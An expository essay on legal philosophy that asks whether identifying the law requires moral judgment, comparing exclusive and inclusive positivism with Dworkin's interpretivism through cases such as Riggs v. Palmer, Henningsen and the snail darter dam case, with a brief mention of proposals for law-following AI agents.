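# Does identifying the law require moral judgment? Dworkin, inclusive positivism and exclusive positivism

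## What it means to identify the law

To identify the law is to work out which legal norms exist in a system and what they require. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can do this without making moral judgments. Legal positivists treat law as a human creation and hold that what counts as law in a place depends on social facts about what people there have said, done, accepted or decided. An observer can state these facts without judging whether any of it was good. Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013), an American philosopher and positivism's most influential critic, held that identifying the law always requires moral judgment. Positivists then disagreed about how much of his view to accept.

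Two British statutes show why it is not obvious whether identifying the law requires moral judgment. Section 81 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* makes it unlawful to drive faster than 30 miles per hour on a "restricted road". Under section 82, an English road is restricted if its street lamps are no more than 200 yards apart, unless the traffic authority has directed otherwise. To find the limit on a lit English street, a lawyer has to read the Act, check for any such direction and perhaps measure the distance between the lamps. In Wales the limit has been 20 since 17 September 2023 under the *Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*, which requires "30" in section 81 to be read as "20". Welsh drivers who disagree about whether the lower limit is a good idea will still agree on what it is.

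Suppose a gym's contract lets it keep a full year's fees when a member cancels in the second month. Under section 62 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. To count as unfair, a term must tilt the two sides' rights and obligations against the consumer so far that there is "a significant imbalance", and it must do this in breach of good faith. In *Unfair contract terms* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the rule, ties good faith to fair and open dealing and to "good standards of commercial morality and practice". It expects assessors to weigh both sides' legitimate interests case by case. The guidance describes a 2015 Supreme Court decision about a charge for overstaying two free hours in a retail car park. The court found no breach of good faith because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces, the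 charge was no higher than needed for that purpose, and the signs were clear.

Does a lawyer who concludes that the gym's term is unfair identify the law by making a moral judgment? If so, does this happen only where a statute contains a word like "unfair", or do lawyers also make moral judgments, without noticing, when they identify the speed limit?

The question now has a practical side, because researchers have proposed AI agents constrained by the law instead of by moral values that a developer picks. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates one such proposal, by O'Keefe and co-authors, in which an agent would refuse illegal actions even when they served the person it works for. Such an agent would need moral judgment if identifying the law requires it.

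### Four tasks that lawyers run together

Lawyers and judges often do several tasks together, and arguments about law and morality go wrong when people confuse those tasks.

"Identifying the law" means only two things: finding out which norms are law, and working out what those norms require. Philosophers call the first the question of legal validity, a norm's status as part of the law of a given system. It includes whether the Welsh order is in force and whether the people who made it had the power to do so. An example of the second is deciding whether a road with one broken lamp still counts as lit.

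Establishing that something is law can be much easier than working out what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* points out that lawyers almost never dispute whether what Parliament enacts is law, while appeal courts commonly hear disputes about what a phrase such as "unfair term" means. It compares those disputes with critics' disagreements over the meaning of *Jane Eyre*, which cast no doubt on the fact that Brontë wrote the book. This fairly answers anyone who infers from courtroom disagreement that law cannot have social sources. But it gives no method for finding out what "unfair" covers, which a positivist still needs to explain.

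Judges also have to decide cases that the law leaves open, because courts usually must give the parties an answer. (The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that a legal system could instead make its judges refer such cases to the legislature.) In these cases a judge has discretion, which is freedom to decide by standards that the law does not supply. Few people doubt that judges reason morally when they use discretion, and positivists have no objection. Positivists and Dworkin disagree about which cases the law leaves open. When a court for the first time calls a clause like the gym's unfair, the positivist Joseph Raz (1939–2022) would say that it has settled an open point and so made new law. Dworkin would say that it has worked out what the member's rights already were, though the judge might give the same written reasons on either view.

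Last, a person has to decide whether to obey the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey finds no positivists who argue that valid law always deserves obedience, though critics sometimes accuse them of this. Hart thought that law could create a duty to obey, grounded in fairness and limited by it. Raz denied that even a just state's laws create a general duty to obey. So a person can be certain what the speed limit is and still think it right to break it when driving a dying passenger.

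### Law and its merit

The English jurist John Austin (1790–1859) gave the classic statement of the separation of law from morals in 1832: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." He was arguing against William Blackstone, who had written in his *Commentaries* on English law that human laws contrary to the law of God have no validity. Austin agreed that human laws ought to conform to divine ones, but denied that failing to do so stopped them from being law. Blackstone's remark belongs to natural law theory, which holds that the moral content of a norm partly determines whether it is law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* illustrates this idea with the old maxim that an unjust law is not law.

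Austin insisted on the distinction between what the law is and what it ought to be, even though he called it "simple and glaring". Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, traced the motive to Jeremy Bentham, whose account of law Austin had adopted. Bentham saw two opposite mistakes. The anarchist reasons that a rule ought not to be law, so it is not law and he may ignore it. The reactionary reasons that a rule is law, so it must be as it ought to be, and so he does not criticize it. Bentham's advice was "to obey punctually; to censure freely", though he had watched the French Revolution and knew that laws could become evil enough to raise the question of resistance. He wanted people who faced that question to see clearly that the rule was still law and that they were choosing whether to obey it.

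What we know about foreign and ancient law supports separating identifying the law from judging it morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a historian who knows that Athenian law included ostracism but knows too little about its effects to judge whether it was justified. But ostracism is more like the speed limit than the ban on unfair terms, so the example doesn't settle the harder case of laws that use moral terms.

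On Hart's reading, Bentham and Austin claimed that a rule does not fail to be law merely because it is immoral, and does not become law merely because it would be a good one. Hart said the first claim holds unless there is a constitutional or legal provision to the contrary. He added that Bentham and his followers did not deny that a statute could bring moral principles into a legal system, or bind courts to decide as they thought just. Section 62 looks like such a provision. Someone can accept Austin's remark and still not know whether the gym member's lawyer is making a moral judgment.

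### How officials recognise law, and where its words run out

If merit does not make a norm law, something else must. Austin held that law consists of the commands, backed by threats, of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart found this too crude, partly because many laws are not orders. The rules about wills and contracts, for example, give people powers that they may choose whether to use. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he replaced the sovereign with what he called the rule of recognition, a practice shared by officials that determines which norms count as law in a system.

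The Welsh speed limit, for example, is 20 because the Welsh Ministers made an order under a power given to them by section 81. Section 81 is law because Parliament enacted it. Parliament's enactments are law because British judges and other officials treat them as law, appeal to them when they justify decisions, and criticise colleagues who do not. No further rule makes this rule of recognition valid; it exists because officials practise it. Ordinary citizens need not share the rule or even know of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, Hart required only that citizens generally obey the rules that pass its tests, while officials had to accept those tests as a common standard. He later said explicitly that the tests could include conformity with moral principles.

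A person can know that a rule is law without knowing which cases it covers. In his 1958 article, Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, and he called such cases the core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes fall in what he called the penumbra, where the word "vehicle" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Logic can't settle these cases, because someone must first decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. Critics of positivism thought that law and morals meet here, because whoever decides must have some idea of what the law ought to be. Hart accepted that judges face such choices, but he remarked on how easily people assume that what the law ought to be means what morality says it ought to be.

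The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the core instead. Suppose some people want to set up a truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, everyone would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without consulting the rule's deeper purpose. If he was right, even the easy cases depend on more than the meaning of a word. But they do not necessarily depend on morality, because the purpose of a ban may be a matter of record, something the park committee wrote down when it passed the rule, and a reader can learn it without approving of it. Identifying the purpose requires moral judgment only if the reader has to ask which purpose would make the rule a good one.

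### What makes a statement of law true

The modern positions differ over what makes legal propositions true. Legal propositions are statements such as "murder is a crime here" or "this term does not bind the member". Jiménez (2023), in *Legal Positivism for Legal Officials*, describes the positions in terms of what grounds a legal fact, meaning what the fact ultimately consists in.

Exclusive positivists hold that social facts alone determine what the law is. The best-known version of this view is Raz's sources thesis, that people can identify all law from its social sources without moral argument. An exclusive positivist reads section 62 as an instruction to judges to consider fairness. This does not make fairness part of the law, much as a law that closes a bridge in high winds does not make the weather part of the law. Once a court has ruled on the gym's clause, the ruling is a new source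 that anyone can look up.

Inclusive positivists say that social facts always ground the law and that moral facts do so as well if the system provides for it. By enacting section 62, Parliament made the member's legal position depend in part on whether the term really is unfair. In a country whose parliament never did this, morality would play no part. According to Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, inclusive positivists think a norm's validity can, but need not, depend on its consistency with moral principles, while exclusive positivists think it never can.

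Dworkin's interpretivism holds that social and moral facts always ground the law together, because the law is whatever follows from the morally best interpretation of a community's legal practice. Even the speed limit rests on a moral premise. It is 30 because the best justification of British legal practice gives Parliament's enactments that force, and people don't notice this premise because nobody in a speeding case disputes it. Dworkin still accepted, as positivists do, that a community's law can be morally deficient.

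The three views will often agree on who wins a case. Jiménez thinks that the main theories fit lawyers' shared intuitions about particular cases roughly equally well, and that the argument over law's general nature has reached a stalemate. In the gym case, the three views disagree about whether the court found an existing answer or supplied one and, if it found one, what determined that answer.

### Three senses of "requires moral judgment"

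The question of whether identifying the law requires moral judgment can mean whether moral facts help to make the law what it is (grounding), whether a person must reason morally to find out what the law is (discovery), or whether she must accept as her own view the moral verdict she reaches (endorsement). Dworkin's view, inclusive positivism and exclusive positivism are positions about grounding, but much of the argument about them relies on claims about discovery.

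The car park case separates grounding from moral reasoning. Before the 2015 judgment, a lawyer advising a motorist about an overstaying charge had to weigh the operator's interests against the driver's, but afterwards she could read the judgment. If inclusive positivists are right, fairness still helps to explain why such a charge binds the motorist, so the law is partly grounded in morality even though the lawyer who reads the judgment does no moral reasoning.

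Jiménez defends the reverse combination. On his version of positivism, only social facts ground the law, even when a legal source contains moral language. Such language gives interpreters "a limited authorization" to engage in constrained moral reasoning. This position may be unstable. If a judge can be wrong about fairness, and what the law requires depends on the correct answer, it is hard to see why fairness is not among the grounds of law. A positivist can avoid this problem by saying that the judge is filling a gap in the law, so that her moral reasoning is part of deciding the case and not of identifying the law.

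A person can identify the law, and apply a moral concept in doing so, without endorsing either. Imagine a lawyer who believes that adults should keep every bargain they sign. She can work through section 62, note that the member had no chance to negotiate, and conclude that the gym's term is unfair and not binding, while still thinking that Parliament should never have passed the section. She has used a moral concept competently even though she rejects the outlook behind it.

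A lawyer can sometimes identify the law by describing other people's morals, which is a matter of social fact and takes no moral reasoning of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Supreme Court of Canada, which treats a publication as obscene only if it is harmful, and by "harmful" means what the community regards as degrading or intolerable. A good enough opinion survey could settle that. The CMA's phrase about standards of commercial morality can be read the same way, as referring to the standards that respectable traders in fact hold one another to, and a lawyer could report those without judging them. The phrase can also be read as requiring the standards to be good ones, in which case she has to judge whether they are.

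## Dworkin's argument from legal principles

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart held that a judge who decides a case in a rule's penumbra makes a little new law, much as a legislature does on a larger scale. Dworkin (1967) attacked this account six years later in *The Model of Rules*. He argued that judges in hard cases still apply the law, but turn to legal standards of another kind, which he called principles. He thought positivists had no means of recognising these as law. He relied on two American cases, one about a murderer's inheritance and one about a car.

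### The murderer's inheritance

Francis Palmer, a farmer in northern New York, made a will in 1880 that left small gifts to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and lived with him, feared that Francis was about to change the will and poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. The daughters then sued to stop him from inheriting.

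The written law favoured Elmer. New York's statutes set out how to make, alter and revoke a will. Francis had made his will in due form and never revoked it, and no clause in the statutes barred a murderer from inheriting under his victim's will. The aunts lost at trial and again on appeal. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the judges of the New York Supreme Court, a lower court despite its name, remarked that the case might prompt lawmakers to create such a bar, but said they could not declare one themselves because the legislature had not done so.

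The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed that judgment by five votes to two in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Judge Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the property. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* describes his two arguments for avoiding that result.

Earl first appealed to what the lawmakers intended. He reasoned that they wanted beneficiaries to receive their gifts but could never have meant a beneficiary to gain by murdering the person who made the will. He borrowed from Francis Bacon the technique of imagining the lawmaker present, asking him whether he meant to cover this case, and giving the answer he would have given as "an upright and reasonable man". Earl then appealed to "general, fundamental maxims of the common law", which he thought could control the operation of any statute or contract,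 including the maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. He also relied on *New York Mutual Life Insurance v. Armstrong*, an 1886 decision in which the United States Supreme Court denied an insurance payout to a man who had murdered the person whose life he had insured.

A judge who appeals to intention is already asking what a decent person would say, although the question looks like one of social fact, about what certain legislators had in mind. Nobody in the legislature seems to have thought about murderous grandsons, and Bacon's imaginary lawmaker, whom the judge consults, has to be upright. Dworkin was more interested in the maxims, because there Earl relied on a standard outside the statute and did not claim to find it in the statute's words.

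Judge Gray, dissenting, wrote that he would have liked to agree with views "which commend themselves to the conscience", but that the question did not lie in the domain of conscience. He argued that the legislature had taken complete control of how people dispose of property at death and had left the courts no room to adjust the results. Disinheriting Elmer would mean writing another will for Francis and giving the estate to people he might not have chosen. It would also add a penalty to the one the criminal law had already imposed.

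### The Plymouth

Dworkin's other case was the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc* (1960). In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard a noise as if something had cracked, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The car was too badly damaged for anyone to tell whether a part had been defective before the crash, so the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim and let the jury consider only the implied warranty. This is a promise, which the law reads into a sale, that the goods are reasonably fit for use.

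A clause in the 65 lines of fine print on the back of the order form, which Claus had not read, excluded every warranty except a promise by Chrysler, the manufacturer. Chrysler agreed, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, to replace parts that it agreed were defective. New Jersey's sales statute allowed a buyer and seller to vary or exclude a warranty by express agreement, but the court refused to enforce the exclusion, and the Henningsens won.

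Dworkin pointed out that the judges relied on a mixture of standards. Some favoured Chrysler: people should be free to make their own contracts, and someone who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it. Others favoured the Henningsens: freedom of contract has limits, the maker of something as necessary and complicated as a car owes its buyers special care, and courts should not let themselves be used as instruments of injustice. None of these standards settles the case as a rule would, so the judges had to decide how much each one counted.

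### Rules apply or do not; principles have weight

Dworkin held that a rule applies in an "all-or-nothing fashion". If the law requires three witnesses to a will and a will has only two, it is invalid. When two rules conflict, at least one of them must be invalid or contain an exception, and a complete statement of a rule would list its exceptions.

A principle can bear on a case without deciding it. The law often lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may gain a legal right to keep crossing it. In Dworkin's view, the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong gives a reason against the trespasser, but other reasons outweigh it. He did not think that a better statement of the principle would list trespassers as an exception. Being outweighed there did not weaken the principle, which still counted against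 Elmer Palmer. Dworkin used "principle" only for requirements of justice or fairness, and called a standard that sets a goal for the community, such as fewer car accidents, a "policy".

Dworkin asked whether a judge who must weigh principles is free to decide as she likes. He thought positivists had blurred several meanings of "discretion", and he explained them with the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If a lieutenant orders the sergeant to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant must use judgment because experience is hard to measure, but he can still choose wrongly by that standard. This is discretion in a weak sense. In another weak sense, an official has discretion if nobody can overturn the decision, as when a baseball umpire rules whether the runner reached the base before the ball. If the lieutenant says only to take any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion,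 because the order gives no standard for the choice. People may still call his choice stupid or unfair, but they can't accuse him of disobeying.

Everyone agrees that judges have discretion in the sense that they must use judgment, so a positivist who means only this is claiming nothing controversial. Dworkin argued that judges who make new law must have strong discretion, and he thought that court practice was evidence against their having it. Lawyers in hard cases argue that existing authorities entitle their clients to win, and they almost never tell the judge that no law governs the matter and invite her to legislate. Making new law also raises a problem of fairness. If the Court of Appeals made a new law in 1889, it used that law to take from Elmer an estate that had been his since his grandfather died in 1882.

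Hart eventually answered that his view did not require strong discretion in this sense. He agreed that standards narrow a judge's choice and that, unlike a legislature, she may decide only the case in front of her and cannot introduce sweeping reforms. But several outcomes may still be consistent with all those standards, and a judge who picks one of them makes law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports him: the American constitution forbids Congress to set one speed limit for men and another for women, yet nobody doubts that Congress makes law when it sets a speed limit. Hart seems right, because principles can constrain a judge and still leave her more than one answer. Dworkin needs a further argument to show that they always leave only one.

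The complaint that it is unfair for judges to make law after the event is harder to dismiss. Hart could reply that where the law is open, nobody has a firm expectation for the judge to upset, but this reply fits Elmer's case poorly, because he had the text of the statutes and two courts on his side. Still, the unfairness is weak evidence that judges never make law this way, since a practice can be unfair and still exist. It gives judges a reason to avoid doing it, or to avoid admitting it.

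### The argument in three premises

With the cases and distinctions in place, Dworkin's main argument can take this form:

1. In hard cases, judges treat some principles as binding on them.
2. Principles that bind judges in this way are part of the law.
3. These principles are not law because of where they came from, that is, because some person or body adopted them in some recognised way.

So no test of origin identifies all the law.

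Positivists disagree about which premise to reject. Those who hold that judges have strong discretion in every hard case deny premise 1, since they think Earl was free to use the maxim about wrongdoers or to ignore it. Exclusive positivists such as Raz usually grant that judges treat principles as binding, but reject premise 2 for some principles and premise 3 for others. They hold that a principle with a source in past rulings or custom is law, so premise 3 is false of it. If a principle has no source, they deny that it is law, even when a judge has a duty to apply it, so premise 2 is false of it.

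Inclusive positivists can accept all three premises and the conclusion. They reject Dworkin's further assumption that a positivist's rule of recognition must identify law by its origin, which he needed for the conclusion to refute positivism. If officials in New York share a practice of treating certain moral principles as law because those principles are sound, that practice is itself a social fact.

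### Did the judges think themselves bound?

The evidence for premise 1 is what judges write, and judges have reasons to present their choices as obligations. Meyer (2024), in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, a history of the litigation, argues that the judges in *Riggs* did this. The trial court had sent Elmer to a new reformatory instead of giving him the usual sentence of life in prison. The reformatory paroled him in 1886, so he was free and ready to collect his inheritance when the case reached the Court of Appeals. The majority opinion mentions neither the light sentence nor the parole. Meyer thinks that the five judges in the majority could not tolerate a murderer who had been punished so lightly also profiting from his crime, and that the outcome "dictated the selection of principles".

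This hypothesis attributes private motives to men who left no admission of them, and Meyer claims only to have tested it as far as the surviving evidence allows. He has firmer evidence about how the decision was received. For about thirty years most of the American state courts that faced similar cases refused to follow *Riggs*, and leading scholars thought it untenable. In 1896 the Court of Appeals itself reached the same kind of result by a different route, using its powers in equity, which allow courts to prevent people from using their legal rights unconscionably. Later generations, including Dworkin's, nonetheless treated the *Riggs* opinion as a model of legal reasoning.

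A defender of Dworkin can reply that the other courts also weighed principles but gave more weight to the principle of deference to the legislature. Perhaps they did, but if that description fits both the court that disinherited Elmer and the courts that let other murderers inherit, neither set of decisions is much evidence that judges weigh principles.

Dworkin's argument also needs a principle that was clearly binding and clearly without a source at the same time, and *Riggs*, his most famous example, fits that description poorly. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, judges have by now cited *Riggs* many hundreds of times, and the bar on murderers inheriting is firmly established in New York law. A New York judge today is clearly not free to ignore the bar, but it now has an obvious source in *Riggs*. In 1889, when its source was less obvious, Earl and Gray disagreed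 about whether it bound the judges.

### Does a binding standard have to be law?

Raz and other exclusive positivists reply that even if judges have a duty to apply certain principles, it does not follow that those principles belong to their legal system. An English court hearing a dispute over a contract that the parties placed under French law must apply French law, and errs if it does so incorrectly, but French law does not thereby become part of English law. Similarly, a New York judge who divides an estate equally between two daughters must divide correctly, and a higher court would correct a mistake, but arithmetic is not part of New York law. On this view, a principle of fairness can also bind a judge without being law.

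Dworkin had already made an argument that seems to answer this objection. Courts sometimes overrule their own precedents, and they sometimes read a statute against its literal wording, as in *Riggs*. Only standards such as respect for precedent and deference to the legislature stop them from doing so whenever they dislike a rule, and these standards are principles. If judges were free to ignore these principles, no rule would bind judges either, and hardly anything would be left for a positivist to call law.

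This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that principles are optional. It is weaker against Raz, who can agree that they bind and still deny that everything binding is law. Dworkin also picked the principles here for which a social source is easiest to find. American judges defer to legislatures as a matter of practice, and this deference is close to being part of the rule of recognition itself.

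The two comparisons help the exclusive positivist less than they first appear to. French law has its own sources, to which an English legal rule directs the judge, so it is a poor match for a moral principle that has no source. Arithmetic is a better match because nobody enacted it, but it helps to determine what the law requires. If an estate is worth $10,000 and the will divides it equally between two daughters, each has a legal right to $5,000 before any judge does the sum. If moral principles worked the same way, they would help to settle what New York's laws give to whom without being among those laws. Since identifying the law includes working out what it requires, the lawyer would still have to reason morally. Raz therefore has to explain why a court that applies fairness makes new law while a court that does a sum does not. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't explain this, but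 Raz has a separate explanation based on the kind of authority that law claims.

### Do principles have sources?

Dworkin defended premise 3 by arguing that legal principles arise from "a sense of appropriateness developed in the profession and the public over time". He acknowledged that a lawyer who defends a principle will cite cases and statutes that seem to rest on it, and that a principle with no such support would probably fail. But he denied that anyone could write a formula for how much support, and what kind, makes a principle law. Principles lose their force as people stop thinking them fair, rather than by courts repealing them as a legislature repeals a statute.

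Raz replied in 1972 that this underestimates what a positivist can count as a source. Some statements of principle summarise existing rules. Others become law through judicial custom, when judges regularly rely on a principle and regard themselves as obliged to, whatever its merit. Hart's rule of recognition might need an amendment to include such customs, but the amended test would still depend only on social facts. No precise formula is needed for when a custom exists. People can be unsure whether a village has a custom of leaving gates open without thinking that the answer depends on morality.

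Both of Dworkin's cases contain evidence for this reply. Earl called his maxims part of the common law and could cite the *Armstrong* decision. The Supreme Court of New Jersey described a "trend and a design in legislative and judicial thinking" toward protecting buyers, and noted that courts already disfavoured clauses limiting a seller's obligations and read them strictly against the seller. A lawyer could have reported all of this in 1960 without judging whether buyers deserved the protection.

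It is much harder to find a source for a principle's weight. Gray could have accepted that the common law disapproved of people profiting from their crimes and still denied that this was enough to displace a detailed statute. *Armstrong*, which concerned an insurance policy, did not settle that. Raz would call the law unsettled at this point, and Dworkin would say that the majority gave the principle the right weight. They are again disagreeing about whether the law already contained an answer, and no longer about whether the principle existed, although the argument was supposed to depend on that.

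### The line between rules and principles

Critics attacked the distinction itself almost immediately. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion that judges have no discretion and the framework of rules and principles on which it rests. *Riggs* itself poses a difficulty for that framework. The law of wills looks like a set of rules, and Francis's will satisfied them, but a principle prevented them from taking effect. If so, those rules did not apply in an all-or-nothing fashion. Dworkin could reply that the rules had an exception for murderers all along. But then any rule may have exceptions that nobody has thought of, supplied by principles that nobody has yet weighed against it, and no lawyer could write the complete statement of a rule that is supposed to distinguish rules from principles.

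Raz thought that rules and principles differ in degree. Rules tend to prescribe fairly specific acts and principles very unspecific ones, but rules, like principles, can conflict and need weighing against each other. Hart came to a similar view. "Drive carefully" and "keep your promises" are intermediate cases, and it is not obvious that a lawyer would gain anything by classifying them as rules or principles.

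Dworkin's argument does not depend on a sharp distinction between rules and principles. Its three premises concern standards that bind judges but lack the sort of origin positivism requires of law, and the premises can hold whether those standards differ from rules in kind or only in how vague they are. Without the sharp distinction, though, the title "The Model of Rules" is less apt, because it portrays positivism as a theory that can account only for rules.

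### How the argument divided positivists

Dworkin's argument defeats the view that a lawyer could find all of New York's law by collecting the rules that particular bodies had laid down. It also makes it hard to maintain that judges are simply free when no clear rule settles a case. Hart said little about principles in his 1961 book and later admitted that this was a fault.

But the argument does not show that identifying the law requires moral judgment. The principle that no one may profit from his own wrong has moral content, yet a foreign observer who rejected it could still report that New York's judges accept it. To show that the observer must reason morally, Dworkin had to make the stronger claim that nobody can tell which principles belong to the law, or how much they weigh, without asking which of them best justify the community's legal practice. He developed that claim in his later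 work.

Before 1967, positivists could say that law depends on social facts without specifying whether those facts might, in some places, make moral soundness a condition of being law. After Dworkin's argument, they had to decide. The American philosopher Jules Coleman and, eventually, Hart said that social facts could have this effect, which made them inclusive positivists. If New York's officials had a practice of treating moral soundness as a condition of law, then in 1889 either Earl or Gray was mistaken about the law partly because he was mistaken about what fairness required. Raz denied that social facts could ever make moral soundness a condition of law.

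## Dworkin's interpretivism: law as the best justification of legal practice

Exclusive and inclusive positivists answered Dworkin's argument from principles in different ways, but both assumed that officials agree about what makes something law. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin argued that judges often disagree about this, and that nobody can explain these disagreements without accepting that statements of law rest partly on moral judgment.

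### Judges who agree on the facts

Dworkin called the facts that make a statement of law true its "grounds". In California, roughly, the grounds of a speed limit are that most legislators voted for a bill setting it and the governor signed the bill. Two lawyers may disagree about whether the governor signed, which Dworkin called an empirical disagreement. Or they may agree on all such facts and still disagree about what makes a statement of California law true, which he called a theoretical disagreement.

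One of his main examples was *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, a 1978 United States Supreme Court case. *The “Hart-Dworkin” Debate* (Shapiro 2007) describes how conservation groups sued to stop a federal agency from finishing a $100 million dam because it threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish of no particular scientific or economic interest. The agency had built much of the dam before Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, admitted that stopping the project would waste an enormous amount of public money, but he thought the text clearly required it and found no sign that Congress had wanted anything else. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought a court should look for a reading with "some modicum of common sense" and avoid an absurd one unless Congress had clearly chosen the absurdity.

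On Dworkin's reading, Burger and Powell both accepted that the Act was valid, that stopping the dam was wasteful and that Congress had never considered a nearly finished dam. They disagreed about whether the absurdity of a result affects what a statute requires. Dworkin thought that positivists could not make sense of this disagreement, because they hold that consensus among officials fixes the grounds of law. On that view, without consensus there are no grounds to disagree about, so the two judges must really have been arguing about what the law ought to be. Dworkin found this hard to believe of Burger, who ruled for a result he thought was bad policy.

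### The semantic sting

Dworkin also tried to explain why positivists insist on consensus. He thought they assumed that people share a concept only if they apply it by the same criteria. If one person uses "bank" to mean the side of a river and another uses it to mean a place that keeps money, they cannot disagree about banks, because they are talking about different things. If "law" worked this way, lawyers who used different tests of what the law is could not disagree about it either. But Burger and Powell were plainly arguing about the same thing. Dworkin concluded that people can share the concept of law without sharing criteria for it, and he said that anyone who overlooks this has suffered the "semantic sting".

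Few positivists think the semantic sting damages their view. Raz and others replied that positivism does not depend on this theory of meaning. Hart's consensus is a practice among the officials of a particular system, and it determines which norms are law there whether or not people everywhere use the word "law" by the same tests. Shapiro accepts this reply but points out that it does not explain the dam case. If a shared practice fixes the grounds of law, it is still puzzling how the people who share it can disagree about those grounds. He suspects that some positivists ignored this puzzle because they confused it with the semantic sting.

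### Courtesy and constructive interpretation

Dworkin explained his own solution with an imaginary community that has rules of courtesy. Peasants, for example, take off their hats to nobles. For a while everyone follows the rules without asking why. Then people come to think that courtesy has a point, such as showing respect to those who deserve it, and that what courtesy requires depends on that point. Someone who decides that people earn respect by age or achievement rather than birth will conclude that courtesy does not require the peasant to take off his hat to the young lord. His neighbours may disagree, but they will all be arguing about what courtesy requires, not proposing to replace it.

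Dworkin divided this kind of reasoning into stages. At the preinterpretive stage, people agree roughly on which rules and habits belong to the practice. At the interpretive stage, someone proposes a justification that explains why a practice of that general kind is worth having. At the postinterpretive stage, she revises her view of what the practice requires to fit this justification better, and she may decide that some accepted rules were mistakes. Dworkin called the whole process constructive interpretation and described it as "imposing purpose on an object or practice" to make it the best example of its kind that it can be.

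In law, the preinterpretive material consists of the statutes, rulings and professional habits that lawyers already treat as relevant. Dworkin thought that lawyers also share an abstract idea of law's point, which is to let governments use force only in ways that past political decisions license. They disagree about why that restriction is valuable, and so about what past decisions license. On this account, Burger and Powell disagreed about how courts ought to treat an elected legislature. Since that is partly a moral question, they could sincerely disagree about the law while agreeing about the facts.

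The legal philosopher John Gardner observed that Dworkin's *Law's Empire* requires law to have a purpose that unites all of it and distinguishes it from everything else, without committing to a final view of what that purpose is. Writers in Hart's tradition deny that law has any such purpose. They would say that law, like writing, serves many ends, some of them bad.

Critics can also ask why interpretation has to look for value at all. An anthropologist could record when the villagers take off their hats, and what they think it means, without finding anything good in it. Dworkin answered that she would be reporting what the villagers believe about courtesy, whereas a villager wants to know which of those beliefs are right. He thought that a lawyer is in the villager's position. This seems right about a judge who believes in her legal system, but it is less clear about a lawyer who despises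 the system and still advises clients on it successfully. Dworkin accepted that people can intelligibly say that the Nazis had law, using "law" in the preinterpretive sense, and that an outsider can work out how judges who believe in a wicked system would decide. A positivist will reply that such an outsider has identified the law.

Interpretation does not always require moral judgment. In *Might Laws Be Interpretive Works in Progress?*, a workshop draft, Schroeder (2025) explores the idea that individual laws are what he calls interpretive objects. He suggests that philosophers have mistaken laws for artifacts because laws are so closely connected to things people make, such as texts. He does not claim to have proved this, and he distinguishes it from Dworkin's view, which concerns the concept of law and not what kind of object a law is. His example of an interpretive object is a natural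 rock above Los Angeles that looks as if an eagle with spread wings were about to fly out of it. To say where the eagle begins and ends, a viewer has to find the boundaries that make it look most like an eagle, which takes no moral judgment. So even if laws are interpretive objects, identifying one requires moral reasoning only if being a good example of a law depends partly on being morally good.

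### Fit, justification and integrity

For Dworkin, a judge interprets legal practice by applying two tests, fit and justification. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire*, fit concerns how well a proposed rationale matches past decisions and how many of them the judge would have to treat as mistakes. Justification concerns whether the rationale shows the practice in its best light as a matter of political morality and whether it would give acceptable results in future cases.

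Dworkin compared the judge to one of several novelists who take turns writing a book, a chapter each. Suppose they are writing *A Christmas Carol* and the next author must decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or a decent man whom greed has spoiled. If she joins near the end, after Scrooge has begun to repent, the first reading no longer fits. If she joins early, both readings fit, and she has to choose the one that makes the better novel. She has to continue the existing book, but the earlier chapters don't fully determine what she writes.

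Dworkin called his theory "law as integrity" and set it against two rivals, conventionalism and pragmatism. Conventionalists hold that legal rights extend only as far as agreed conventions do, and that judges make new law beyond that point. Pragmatists hold that judges should make whatever decision is best for the future and have no duty of consistency with the past. Dworkin argued that conventionalism fits legal practice badly because lawyers treat controversial questions as questions about the law and study the legal materials closely to answer them. He thought pragmatism also fits badly because judges care about consistency with past decisions for its own sake.

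For Dworkin, integrity is the political ideal that a government should act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. He illustrated it with what he called checkerboard statutes. Suppose that a country is divided over abortion and its parliament compromises by allowing it only to women born in odd-numbered years. Each side might prefer this to losing outright, yet almost everyone would find the statute objectionable. Dworkin thought that integrity, rather than justice or fairness, explains the objection, because the state would be relying on a principle for some women and denying it for others. In his view, judges should therefore assume, as far as possible, that a single author, "the community personified", created all legal rights and duties.

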